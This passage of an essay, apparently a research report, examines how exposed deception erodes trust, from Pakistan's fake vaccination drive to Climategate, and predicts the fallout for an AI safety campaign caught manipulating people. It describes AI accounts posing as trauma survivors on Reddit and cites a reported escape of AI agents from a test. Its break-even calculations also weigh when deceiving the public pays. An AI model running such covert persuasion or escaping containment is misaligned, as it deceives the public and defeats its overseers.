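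American forces had killed bin Laden in Pakistan only two months before the *Guardian* story, and the raid could have turned many of the same parents against anything that looked Western. The method can't separate anger about the raid from anger about the ruse.

The other doubt is about the records. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose on a vaccination card. Only 3.6% of parents said they had not vaccinated their child against polio, and the share was even lower in the later survey. Parents may well exaggerate, but a child who received polio drops at the door without having them recorded on a card would also count as unvaccinated. The share of parents with a card did not change after the exposure, which is somewhat reassuring.

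Polio cases also suggest that the fall in vaccination was real. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with 0.83 more cases per district a year after the exposure, compared with an average of 0.89. Since only about one infected child in 200 shows symptoms, even a few extra cases can mean the virus has spread widely. But Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann had case figures for only four years, and none for 2012 or 2013.

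The effect was weaker for children born after mid-2012, so the worst of it lasted about a year. Around that time, vaccinators began working with local religious leaders and carrying religious books and videos that endorsed vaccines. This may have restored trust, or the story may have faded on its own. The consequences probably lasted longer than the distrust, because parents who don't vaccinate a child in the first few months rarely do so later.

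Trust does not always return so quickly. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann contrast their result with research on the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers denied treatment to Black men with syphilis to observe the disease. After the public found out, Black men near Tuskegee used formal medical care less, and such effects appear to last for generations. The Tuskegee researchers had harmed their patients, whereas the vaccines in Abbottabad were safe as far as anyone knows.

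### The motive and the messenger

At best, the CIA meant the ruse to protect bin Laden's future victims, not the patients. Vaccination fell most where voters were most sympathetic to the CIA's enemies, and few parents there would have counted that purpose in its favour. The Pakistan study is therefore poor evidence of how people would react to a doctor who exaggerated a vaccine's benefits to protect more children. They might forgive her more easily because she meant to help, but they would have better reason to doubt the vaccine because her lie was about the vaccine itself.

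The other difficulty is that many parents heard about the ruse from the Taliban. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared districts using a survey of 7,648 people and found that vaccination fell more where more people got their news from religious leaders, relatives and traditional gatherings. If the news alone had been enough to put parents off, vaccination should have fallen most where people followed Pakistan's mainstream media, which covered the story well and generally supported vaccines. The survey dates from 2013, though, so the events may have influenced some answers.

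The difference between girls and boys also suggests that propaganda mattered. According to the rumours, the vaccines would sterilise girls in particular. Nothing about the ruse supported this, but girls' vaccination rates fell by about 3 percentage points more than boys' for polio and for diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus. The difference for measles could be due to chance. The Taliban had been right that a vaccinator could be a spy, and some parents seem to have concluded that the Taliban were right about sterilisation too. The exposure may have raised trust in the Taliban as much as it lowered trust in health workers.

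No one can say how much of the fall would have happened without the propaganda. The Taliban had spread similar rumours for years before the ruse, so the propaganda probably worked better once part of it had come true.

Vaccines may also be unusually easy to discredit. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann point out that people can hardly learn from experience whether a vaccine works, because other people's immunity also protects them. A father who distrusts a painkiller can try it and see whether it helps, but if he refuses polio drops for his son, he will probably see no sign that he was wrong, because most unvaccinated children stay healthy.

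### One misleading advertisement and the next

In experiments, no group like the Taliban publicises the deception, so any spillover has to come from people's own reasoning. *The Defensive Consumer* (Darke and Ritchie, 2007) reports studies in which consumers encountered a deceptive advertisement and then judged later ones. Darke and Ritchie were concerned with everyday deceptions, such as advertising a discount on computer printers that turn out to be refurbished.

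Deceived consumers viewed later claims more negatively, whether they came from the same advertiser or from advertisers who had not deceived them. Distrust carried over to companies in other regions and to other kinds of products and claims. It hurt even advertisers with superior products. The distrust still affected how people responded to advertisements they saw 24 hours after the deception, according to Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, a university news article.

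Darke and Ritchie call the process defensive stereotyping. The deception made people see advertising in general as dishonest, and they judged the next advertisement by that stereotype. Distrust spread through the category the advertisements shared. A shared tactic can't explain the whole effect, because people also became suspicious of claims unlike the one that had fooled them.

The stereotype is easy to trigger. Ray also describes experiments with 102 people who bought sunglasses at a sales kiosk. The clerk flattered some of them before the sale and others afterwards, and only chatted with the rest. Shoppers tended to distrust flattery even after they had paid, when the clerk had no obvious reason to flatter them. Distrust of one advertiser or salesperson therefore spreads easily to others, because the public already thinks badly of them. Doctors and scientists have better reputations,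 so one liar among them may do less harm to the others. In Pakistan the harm was greatest among people who already had reason to suspect Western medicine.

A product can also disappoint people without anyone having lied. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010), in *Great expectations and broken promises*, found that the distrust this causes can extend to unrelated products and companies. Some of the distrust that spreads after a deceptive advertisement may therefore come from disappointment, which an honest failure could also cause. People who feel let down by one company seem to become more careful with the next, whatever the reason for the failure.

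Correcting a false claim can itself do harm, and what it harms depends on people's earlier opinions. *Intended and Unintended Effects* examines corrective advertising, in which a company corrects its own deceptive claims. People who had thought well of the company lowered their opinion of it, while those who had thought badly of it lowered their opinion of the brand. A campaign group that corrects itself might similarly lose standing with its supporters and lead its critics to think less of the cause.

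### When the damage stays with the culprit

Chen (2025), in *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust*, calls distrust a systemic risk, but it does not inevitably spread to others. In an online experiment reported in *Assessing the Impact of Scandals on Brand Attitude*, 140 adults generally thought worse of a brand when a scandal involved the brand itself than when it involved an athlete connected with it. This is weak evidence that distrust does not always spread, because the athlete's scandal could still have harmed the brand to a lesser degree.

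Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless reported in *Scandals and the Public's Trust in Politicians* (1992) that thinking about a politician involved in a scandal lowered people's trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in particular politicians who had not been involved. They explained that people include the culprit when they judge politicians as a group, which lowers their view of the group, but compare individual politicians with the culprit, which makes those politicians seem more honest.

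Both effects can occur in the same person, so whether a poll finds spillover may depend on its wording. After a lie is exposed, people might report less trust in "scientists" but trust their own doctor as much as before. A poll that asked only about scientists would then overstate how much people's behaviour is likely to change, since they mostly take advice from someone in particular. Parents in Pakistan could not make this distinction so easily. Real vaccinators went door to door, as Afridi's had, and nothing about them showed that they were not spies.

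### Greenpeace and the Brent Spar

Greenpeace discovered that it had made a false claim in its campaign over the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy that Shell planned to sink in about 2,300 metres of water off Scotland. Greenpeace activists boarded the buoy on April 30, 1995. Shell gave up the plan on June 20, after protests in several countries (Rice, 1996, *The beached buoy*).

On June 16, four days before Shell gave in, Greenpeace claimed that the buoy still contained more than 5,500 tonnes of oil. Shell had put the amount at 100 tonnes, according to Hacke (2023), and later at as little as 50. Greenpeace's figure, based on samples its activists collected on the buoy, was badly wrong. In September, the head of Greenpeace UK, Peter Melchett, admitted the error in a letter to Shell but maintained that stopping the dumping had been right (*Greenpeace Admits Error Against Shell*, Los Angeles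 Times, 1995).

As far as anyone has shown, the error was not deliberate. Paul Horsman, who led Greenpeace's oil campaign, called it "an honest mistake" in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Has industry learned from Brent spar?* (1995). The claim probably did little to win the campaign because it came so late.

Accounts of the damage to Greenpeace differ. Hacke writes that it lost the faith of supporters and the media, particularly in Britain, and quotes the political scientist Grant Jordan's view that Greenpeace had hurt its own image more than Shell's. *Better to blunder than to lie*, an editorial in the British newspaper The Independent, called the error stupid but contrasted Greenpeace's apology with the reluctance of banks and governments to admit their own mistakes. None of these accounts measures public trust, so it is hard to say how many people turned against Greenpeace or for how long.

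Greenpeace complained of a different kind of damage in The Independent's *Brent Spar hangover*, saying the media had decided it was "right on values but wrong on science" and would not look again at scientists who disputed Shell's safety claims. If that was the general view, people had lost trust in Greenpeace's competence more than in its integrity, as one would expect after an honest mistake. But a group that warns people about pollution needs them to trust its figures as well as its values.

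The campaign against dumping at sea did not suffer much from Greenpeace's mistake. Shell had already changed its plans by the time Greenpeace admitted the error, so the correction came too late to reverse the decision, as with the invasion of Iraq. The commission that regulates dumping in the north-east Atlantic called for a moratorium on sinking offshore installations in 1995, and a ban followed in 1998.

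### The climate scientists' emails

In November 2009 someone hacked into servers at the University of East Anglia and published thousands of climate scientists' emails. Critics claimed the emails revealed a conspiracy to hide data and silence dissent, and the affair became known as "Climategate". Official inquiries later cleared the scientists of fraud, although the one led by Muir Russell criticised their lack of openness. The case is therefore mainly evidence of the effects of a largely false accusation of deception.

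In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010. Over that period, Americans became less likely to believe in climate change, less worried about its risks and less trusting of scientists. The researchers concluded that the Climategate emails had a significant effect on belief and trust, but that the loss of trust was mainly among political conservatives and people with a strongly individualistic worldview. The working-paper version adds that Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

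Television weather forecasters know some climate science, and many viewers trust them on the subject. Maibach, Witte and Wilson (2011), in *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, surveyed 571 of them six to ten weeks after the Climategate story broke. Among those who had followed the story, 42% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening. The figure was 57% for conservatives and 15% for liberals. It was 74% among those who already thought global warming was not happening, and 25% among those who thought it was. Forecasters with better professional qualifications reacted much like the others.

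Respondents also rated their trust in various sources of information about climate change on a scale from 1 to 4. The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Source | Followed the story | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| UN climate panel (IPCC) | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| US government weather agencies | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Mainstream news media | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Political leaders | 1.3 | 1.5 |
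| Peer-reviewed journals | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Other weather forecasters | 2.5 | 2.4 |

This looks like spillover, since the weather agencies and the news media did not write the emails. But Maibach and colleagues warn that less trusting forecasters may simply have been more likely to follow the story. The table gives some support to this explanation, since it is hard to see why the emails would have lowered trust in political leaders and the media but barely changed trust in peer-reviewed journals, where climate scientists publish their work.

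The emails seem to have had the most influence on people who already doubted the science, and in Pakistan vaccination fell most where sympathy for the Taliban was strongest. The earlier warning example implied that an exposed lie does the most damage among people who had trusted the source, but it assumes that everyone agrees on what the evidence means. People had to decide for themselves what the emails proved, or take someone's word for it, and those who wanted to reject climate science had a convenient reason to think the worst. A full confession would leave less room for interpretation, and might do more harm among supporters.

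The emails may also have changed fewer minds than the surveys suggest. Big Think reports that an analysis by Jon Krosnick of Stanford University found little effect on public opinion. He thought cooler weather in 2008 was a likelier reason for growing doubt, especially among people who distrusted climate scientists and so relied on the weather they saw themselves. Americans were also worried about unemployment and arguing about health care in 2009, and a few months after the emails appeared, the UN climate panel had to correct an unsupported prediction about Himalayan glaciers.

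Any effect may have been brief. In *Public interest in climate change over the past decade* (2014), William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith found that web searches for sceptical terms rose sharply after the emails and the glacier error, but they found no effect lasting more than a few months. Search volume measures attention more than trust, though, because people can stop searching for a story and still remember its conclusion.

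In the two advocacy cases, the damage did not match the size of the deception. Greenpeace had published a false figure, yet its policy survived. The scientists had not committed fraud, but the accusation still reduced conservatives' trust in them. One likely reason is that Shell had already given up its plan and, The Independent reports, welcomed the apology, whereas opponents of climate policy still had laws to stop and therefore a strong reason to keep the emails in the news.

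## What this predicts for an AI safety campaign exposed as manipulative

Greenpeace made an honest mistake about the Brent Spar, and official inquiries cleared the climate scientists of fraud. A campaign that deliberately misled people about AI would have neither defence. An AI safety campaign here means an organised effort to slow or stop the development of dangerous AI. Suppose a campaign does any of the following, and people find out:

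- It makes a false claim. For example, it announces that an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory during a test, although the campaigners know this never happened.
- It hides a sponsor, such as a company that would gain from rules holding back its rivals.
- It uses covert AI persuaders, such as accounts on internet forums that pose as worried parents but post text written by an AI model.

The campaigners may sincerely believe they are protecting everybody, which would make their deception benevolent. It would also be paternalistic, because some people who knew the facts would accept the danger for the sake of better medicines or higher pay. A sincere warning that turns out to be wrong doesn't count as deception.

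None of the experiments and scandals described so far involves such a campaign, so any prediction has to rely on similar cases. The most similar is an experiment in which researchers secretly used AI to change people's minds.

### The Reddit experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling anyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. AI models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, another model chose the best, and the account posted it after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, models also guessed users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts and tailored the replies accordingly.

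The accounts used false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of them, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. The AI claimed a personal identity in 43% of them and appealed to direct personal experience, which it couldn't have had, in 65%.

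Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to The Decoder, the AI accounts earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about one for every 13. The researchers never told users that they were reading AI-written comments, so the results can't show how much the disguise helped.

The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26. In a statement the moderators passed on, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. They said that the subject's importance to society justified breaking the rule, that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm.

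The moderators did not accept this defence. They complained to the university and asked it to stop the researchers from publishing. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. Researchers can learn less from old posts about how people respond to new arguments, but the example made it harder to claim that the research required deception.

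At first the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but would not oppose publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Public criticism then changed the outcome. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the study "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, as 404 Media reported. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. According to a press article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the university's ethics board had advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules and was planning stricter reviews. The researchers apologised again and permanently stopped using their data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

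The researchers' good motive did little to protect them, and the exposure kept them from publishing the study that was the reason for the deception. The effect on trust is less clear. Some of the roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement were about trust, and Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still believe they were talking to people. One Retraction Watch reader expected to become "unpersuadable" if such comments became common, while another thought that trusting strangers on Reddit had been a mistake anyway. People who comment are seldom typical, though, and these accounts don't measure users' trust before and after the exposure.

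The forum users in the Zurich researchers' study had volunteered to discuss their views with other people, so they may have felt more betrayed than someone who only scrolls past an AI safety campaign's posts. But people would have more reason to suspect the campaign's motives, because it wants a change in the law, while the researchers wanted only data from users.

### Hidden AI and hidden money

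People who use AI can lose others' trust even if they admit it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied how people judge someone who discloses using AI at work. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor dropped by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust seems to fall because people find the use of AI less legitimate. Rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss.

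Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. This creates the dilemma in the paper's title, because disclosure is sure to lose some trust and concealment risks losing more. Suppose disclosure lowers people's trust in a campaign by 18% and exposure would lower it by 30% (the 30% is invented). If concealment doesn't reduce trust unless it is exposed, it loses less trust on average than disclosure as long as the chance of exposure is below 18 ÷ 30, or 60%. A campaign could avoid both losses by having people write its messages.

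A campaign might also have little to gain from hiding its use of AI. In the experiment described earlier, labeling an argument as AI-written did not significantly reduce its effect on opinions about public policy. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two studies with 4,397 British participants in total. A bot that added arguments to group discussions widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was AI. That is a different outcome from persuasion, but the result also suggests a campaign could use AI openly and still have influence.

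Schilke and Reimann's results may understate the damage to a campaign that used covert AI persuaders. A campaign that invents a worried mother hides its use of AI, as a professor does when he doesn't mention his grading software, but it also lies about who holds the opinion. Readers may have counted her as evidence that ordinary people share that opinion.

A case of hidden funding in 2026 involved an AI company rather than its critics. In January, Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had agreed on a single proposal to protect children from AI, after promoting competing ones. OpenAI's support was therefore public. A group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child safety organisations to support the proposal. Gizmodo, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported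 that people involved in the coalition were surprised to learn that OpenAI was funding it.

According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure, but the coalition's requests for support did not disclose that OpenAI was its main funder. Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI, and says its proposals resembled legislation that would have protected AI companies from liability. The organisations that had endorsed the plan learned who was behind the coalition only after some of them had joined together to challenge it.

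In this case, the first people to feel deceived were allies. An AI safety campaign with a secret sponsor would probably have the same problem, since scientists, churches or unions that had lent it their names would have to explain themselves to their members. But the coalition's case involves organisations, not the general public. Readers could also easily assume that OpenAI was acting out of self-interest, while a charity that hid a donor might more easily argue that it meant well.

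### A public that already worries about AI

An AI safety campaign exposed as manipulative would face a public that mostly agrees with its general aim. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) describes a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

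People also distrust the companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) covers a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports low trust in AI itself, and Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement.

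Scientists are more trusted than that. In October 2024, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them. None of these figures measures trust in AI safety groups, so it is hard to say how much trust such a group has to lose.

So far, the political parties disagree less about AI than about scientists. Politico polled 2,064 Americans in September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 vote.

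| Answer | All | Right-wing voters | Left-wing voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| There is a significant risk that it will | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| There is a moderate risk that it will | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| AI development should pause | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| AI development should continue unabated | 31% | 40% | 28% |

Adding up the first three rows, 61% on the right and 72% on the left see at least a moderate risk.

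Public distrust of AI companies could preserve support for the campaign's policy after its manipulation is exposed. The IPS Journal commentary *Tech's own goal* argues that people who distrust an industry tend to want stricter rules for it, as happened with banks after the 2008 financial crisis. It also gives the example of genetically modified food, which about 88% of scientists in one survey considered safe, while the share of Americans who agreed had fallen to 27% by 2020. People who stop trusting a safety campaign may therefore still distrust the companies it criticised and want limits on AI.

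That protection is weaker if people think the campaign and the companies are on the same side. AI companies themselves issue many of the best-known warnings about AI. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave only selected partners access to a powerful new model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his warning that AI could cause a jobs crisis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). OpenAI soon released a security tool and restricted access to it too. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* describes such warnings as partly hype and partly a display of responsibility, and as unlikely to help sell anything.

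People who leave the companies face the same suspicion. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, he wrote that AI companies were gambling with people's lives and that his post was not a marketing ploy. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reports that some commentators were unconvinced.

These are the opinions of a rival and some commentators, so they don't show how many ordinary people see the warnings as marketing. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* comes closer, but it covers why people think companies encourage the use of AI, not why they warn about it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Since 55% of the whole sample favoured slowing down, many people evidently don't treat the warnings as a reason to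 dismiss the danger. Still, the idea that companies use fear to sell AI is already familiar, and a faked warning would support it.

### Predictions

The table compares an exposed campaign with one that argued for the same policy honestly. High confidence means several kinds of evidence agree and nothing about AI seems likely to reverse the result. Low confidence means the evidence conflicts or comes from a few cases with other possible explanations.

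| Outcome | Prediction | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the campaign's word | Falls a lot | High for the direction, moderate for the size | Trust game with lies; false denial of a mistake; exposed front groups; Schilke and Reimann |
| Belief in its good intentions | Falls among people with doubts about its aims, and much less among those who share them | Moderate | Coin-flip games; paternalistic lies; Reddit experiment |
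| Trust in other safety groups | Falls less, and mostly for groups that look similar or had endorsed the campaign | Moderate for the direction, low for the size | Fake vaccination campaign; deceptive advertisements |
| Belief that AI is dangerous | Falls slightly, mainly among people who already doubted it | Low to moderate | Climate scientists' emails; current polls |
| Support for slowing AI | Falls slightly for the general aim, and more for a law that depended on the false claim | Low | Iraq; Brent Spar; current polls |
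| Duration | Years for trust in the campaign, and perhaps months to a year for most other effects | Low | Trust game; fake vaccination campaign; web searches about climate change |

The first prediction is the safest because it depends least on the campaign's motive. In the laboratory, people trusted well-meaning liars with their money but believed them less than they believed honest partners. A campaign about AI depends mainly on being believed, because most people can't inspect an AI model themselves.

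Predicting what people will think of the campaign's intentions is harder, because in the games there was no doubt about who benefited from the lie. The earlier rough calculation suggested that a lie does no harm on average to people's opinion of the liar if 71% to 90% of them have no doubt that it was beneficial. Only 48% of Americans in the Politico poll wanted a pause in AI development, and some of them probably have doubts about a pause. The public as a whole would therefore give the campaign little credit for its motive, even if the campaign's own members forgave it.

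Exposure should damage trust in the campaign more than belief in the danger, because people have other evidence of the danger. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI itself disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked another company's systems. Someone who learns that a campaign invented a similar incident can still remember the real one, though she might also begin to wonder whether it was publicity.

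The prediction about support for slowing AI could fail in two ways. The exposure could come just before a close vote, when even a small fall in support would decide the result. The exposure could also turn AI into a party issue, and then support might keep falling among one party's voters long after people had forgotten the details.

The prediction about how long distrust would last relies on different kinds of evidence. Players in the trust game were still much less willing to trust the liar after several fair rounds, but they had little else to think about. The fall in vaccination in Pakistan was at its worst for about a year. Distrust after the Tuskegee study lasted far longer, but an AI campaign's lie is unlikely to do comparable harm.

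### What would make the damage larger or smaller

If AI turned out to be as dangerous as the campaign had said, support for the policy would probably recover, and historians might judge the campaigners as kindly as they have judged Roosevelt. Trust in the campaign would recover less, because being right about the danger doesn't prove that it will be honest next time. The kind of deception also matters. Exposing a faked test result removes a reason to fear AI, whereas exposing a hidden sponsor doesn't change the strength of the campaign's arguments.

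If an AI safety policy works, no disaster happens, and people can't tell whether the policy prevented one or the danger was never real. Success could then look like evidence that the campaign exaggerated, especially to people who already know it lied.

**Who exposed it.** An AI company or a politician who opposes regulation would probably present the deception as typical of everyone who worries about AI. President Trump already calls such worries a hoax, according to Interia, and a proven hoax would help him make that case. Exposure by an opponent would therefore tend to do more damage to other safety groups and to belief in the risk, although the campaign's supporters might at first dismiss the accusation because of its source. They would find it harder to dismiss if it came from another safety group, so the campaign itself might suffer more. The group that exposed the deception would have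 shown that it puts honesty first, and people might compare it favourably with the campaign.

**Party alignment.** Voters were more lenient towards presidents of their own party in the experiments on war, and the climate scientists' emails mostly affected conservatives. If people associated the AI campaign with one party, that party's supporters might largely excuse the deception while the other party's supporters abandoned the policy. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, which suggests that the first big scandal could affect which party people associate with AI safety. A campaign with donors and speakers from both parties would be harder to dismiss as one party's trick, but it would have fewer loyal supporters to excuse it.

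**Independent sources.** Americans took warnings about Iran seriously soon after the false ones about Iraq, partly because international inspectors had visited Iran's nuclear plants. If government testers, university researchers and the companies themselves reported the same dangers as an AI safety campaign, its exposure would do less damage to belief in the risk and support for the policy. Their reports would do little to restore trust in the campaign itself. The sources also have to be independent, because if the same few donors had paid for most of them, opponents could argue that the deception involved them all.

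**Early confession.** In the advertising experiments, late disclosure did far more damage than early disclosure, so a campaign should disclose its donors and its use of AI before anyone reads its messages. If it has already lied, confessing may help others more than it helps the campaign. The experiments on apologies suggest that confirming the lie will hurt the campaign in the short run, but a confession can also explain the motive, spare allies from defending a false claim, and prevent a second scandal over a false denial. The Zurich researchers approached the moderators themselves but got little credit for it. They did so only after they had finished, and users then waited another 40 days to hear about it.

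### Whether manipulation could still pay

Suppose that manipulation adds 10 percentage points to public support for a policy, compared with an honest campaign. If people find out, support ends up 20 points below what the honest campaign would have achieved. These numbers are only illustrative. If *p* is the probability of exposure, the average effect of the manipulation is

(1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 20 = 10 − 30*p*

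This equals zero when *p* is one third. If exposure is more likely than that, the campaign loses support on average by manipulating people. For other numbers, the break-even probability is

gain ÷ (gain + loss)

A probability of one third may sound high, but a campaign that lasts for years can easily reach it. If the chance of exposure is 10% a year, the chance that it happens within four years is

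1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

The chance of exposure is also 34% if eight people know the secret and each independently has a 5% chance of revealing it. Covert AI persuaders also risk exposure because their messages may remain available to investigators. Jaidka and Ahmed could still examine the Zurich accounts' comments a year later.

The result depends heavily on the size of the gain and the loss, and both may be smaller than in the example. Support for slowing AI would probably fall by less than 20 points, for the reasons given above. The gain is what manipulation adds to an honest campaign, and the studies of openly labelled AI suggest that concealment may add very little. The table shows the break-even probability for different assumptions.

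| Gain from manipulation | Exposure costs 5 points | Exposure costs 20 points | Exposure costs 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 points | 67% | 33% | 20% |

If manipulation gained 10 points of support and exposure lost only 5, the campaign would gain support on average unless the chance of exposure were above 67%. So if the gain really is that large, the argument against manipulation is not very strong when it considers only support for the policy. But this calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. If exposure also set back the work of honest safety groups, which never agreed to the risk, by the equivalent of another 10 points, the break-even probability in the original example would fall from 33% to 25%.

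A campaign may also care more about winning a vote than about its average support. If an honest campaign would reach 45%, a manipulative one could reach 55% and win. Exposure would reduce its support to 25%, but it would have lost at 45% anyway. Campaigners who expect to lose therefore have the most reason to cheat. If an honest campaign would reach 55%, it doesn't need manipulation to win, and exposure could make it lose. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans already thought slowing AI down would be a good thing, so a campaign for that general aim would be closer to this second case. A campaign to stop AI altogether might lose if it were honest.

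### If exposure comes after the decision

A defender of manipulation can reply that exposure matters only if it comes in time. The truth about Iraq's weapons and the Brent Spar's oil came out too late to change either decision. Suppose the total chance of exposure is 60%, but only a quarter of that falls before the vote on a law to slow AI. The chance of exposure in time is then 15%, and the average effect on support at the vote is

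10 − 30 × 0.15 = 5.5 points

So manipulation would help the campaign on the day of the vote, even though the public would probably find out eventually. The defender can add that even a temporary slowdown could give researchers time to make AI safer, and that the slowdown would be worth a later scandal if the danger is as great as the campaign believes.

Deception works best for decisions that are hard to undo. An invasion can't be taken back, but a company can resume training an AI model as soon as the law allows it. A slowdown needs continuing cooperation. Companies have to accept inspections, legislators have to keep funding them, and governments have to keep holding back their own companies. Trump already argues that slowing down might give China an advantage. If the deception were exposed, opponents would have a new argument for repealing the law, and foreign governments would have an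 excuse to leave an agreement. If the chance of exposure is 10% a year, the secret has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of lasting through a ten-year agreement.

The agreement might survive anyway. Countries banned the dumping of offshore installations after Greenpeace admitted its error, and they had reasons other than Greenpeace's figure. A government negotiating a slowdown would presumably consult its own experts instead of relying on a campaign's claims. If inspectors found real dangers every year, the original lie would gradually matter less. The defender's reply is therefore strongest when other evidence could soon support the policy. But honest campaigners could often have used that evidence too, unless nobody could have collected it without the law.

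The reply is weakest for later warnings. AI changes quickly, so a campaign that wins one vote will probably need to warn people about dangers nobody knew of at the time of the vote. As the earlier warning example showed, people learn nothing from a warning they know the source would have given regardless of the facts. Other people could give the warning instead, but they would need the public's trust, which the exposed campaign may also have reduced. If the first law covered only the AI systems of its day, the campaign would have lost its credibility before the more dangerous ones arrived.
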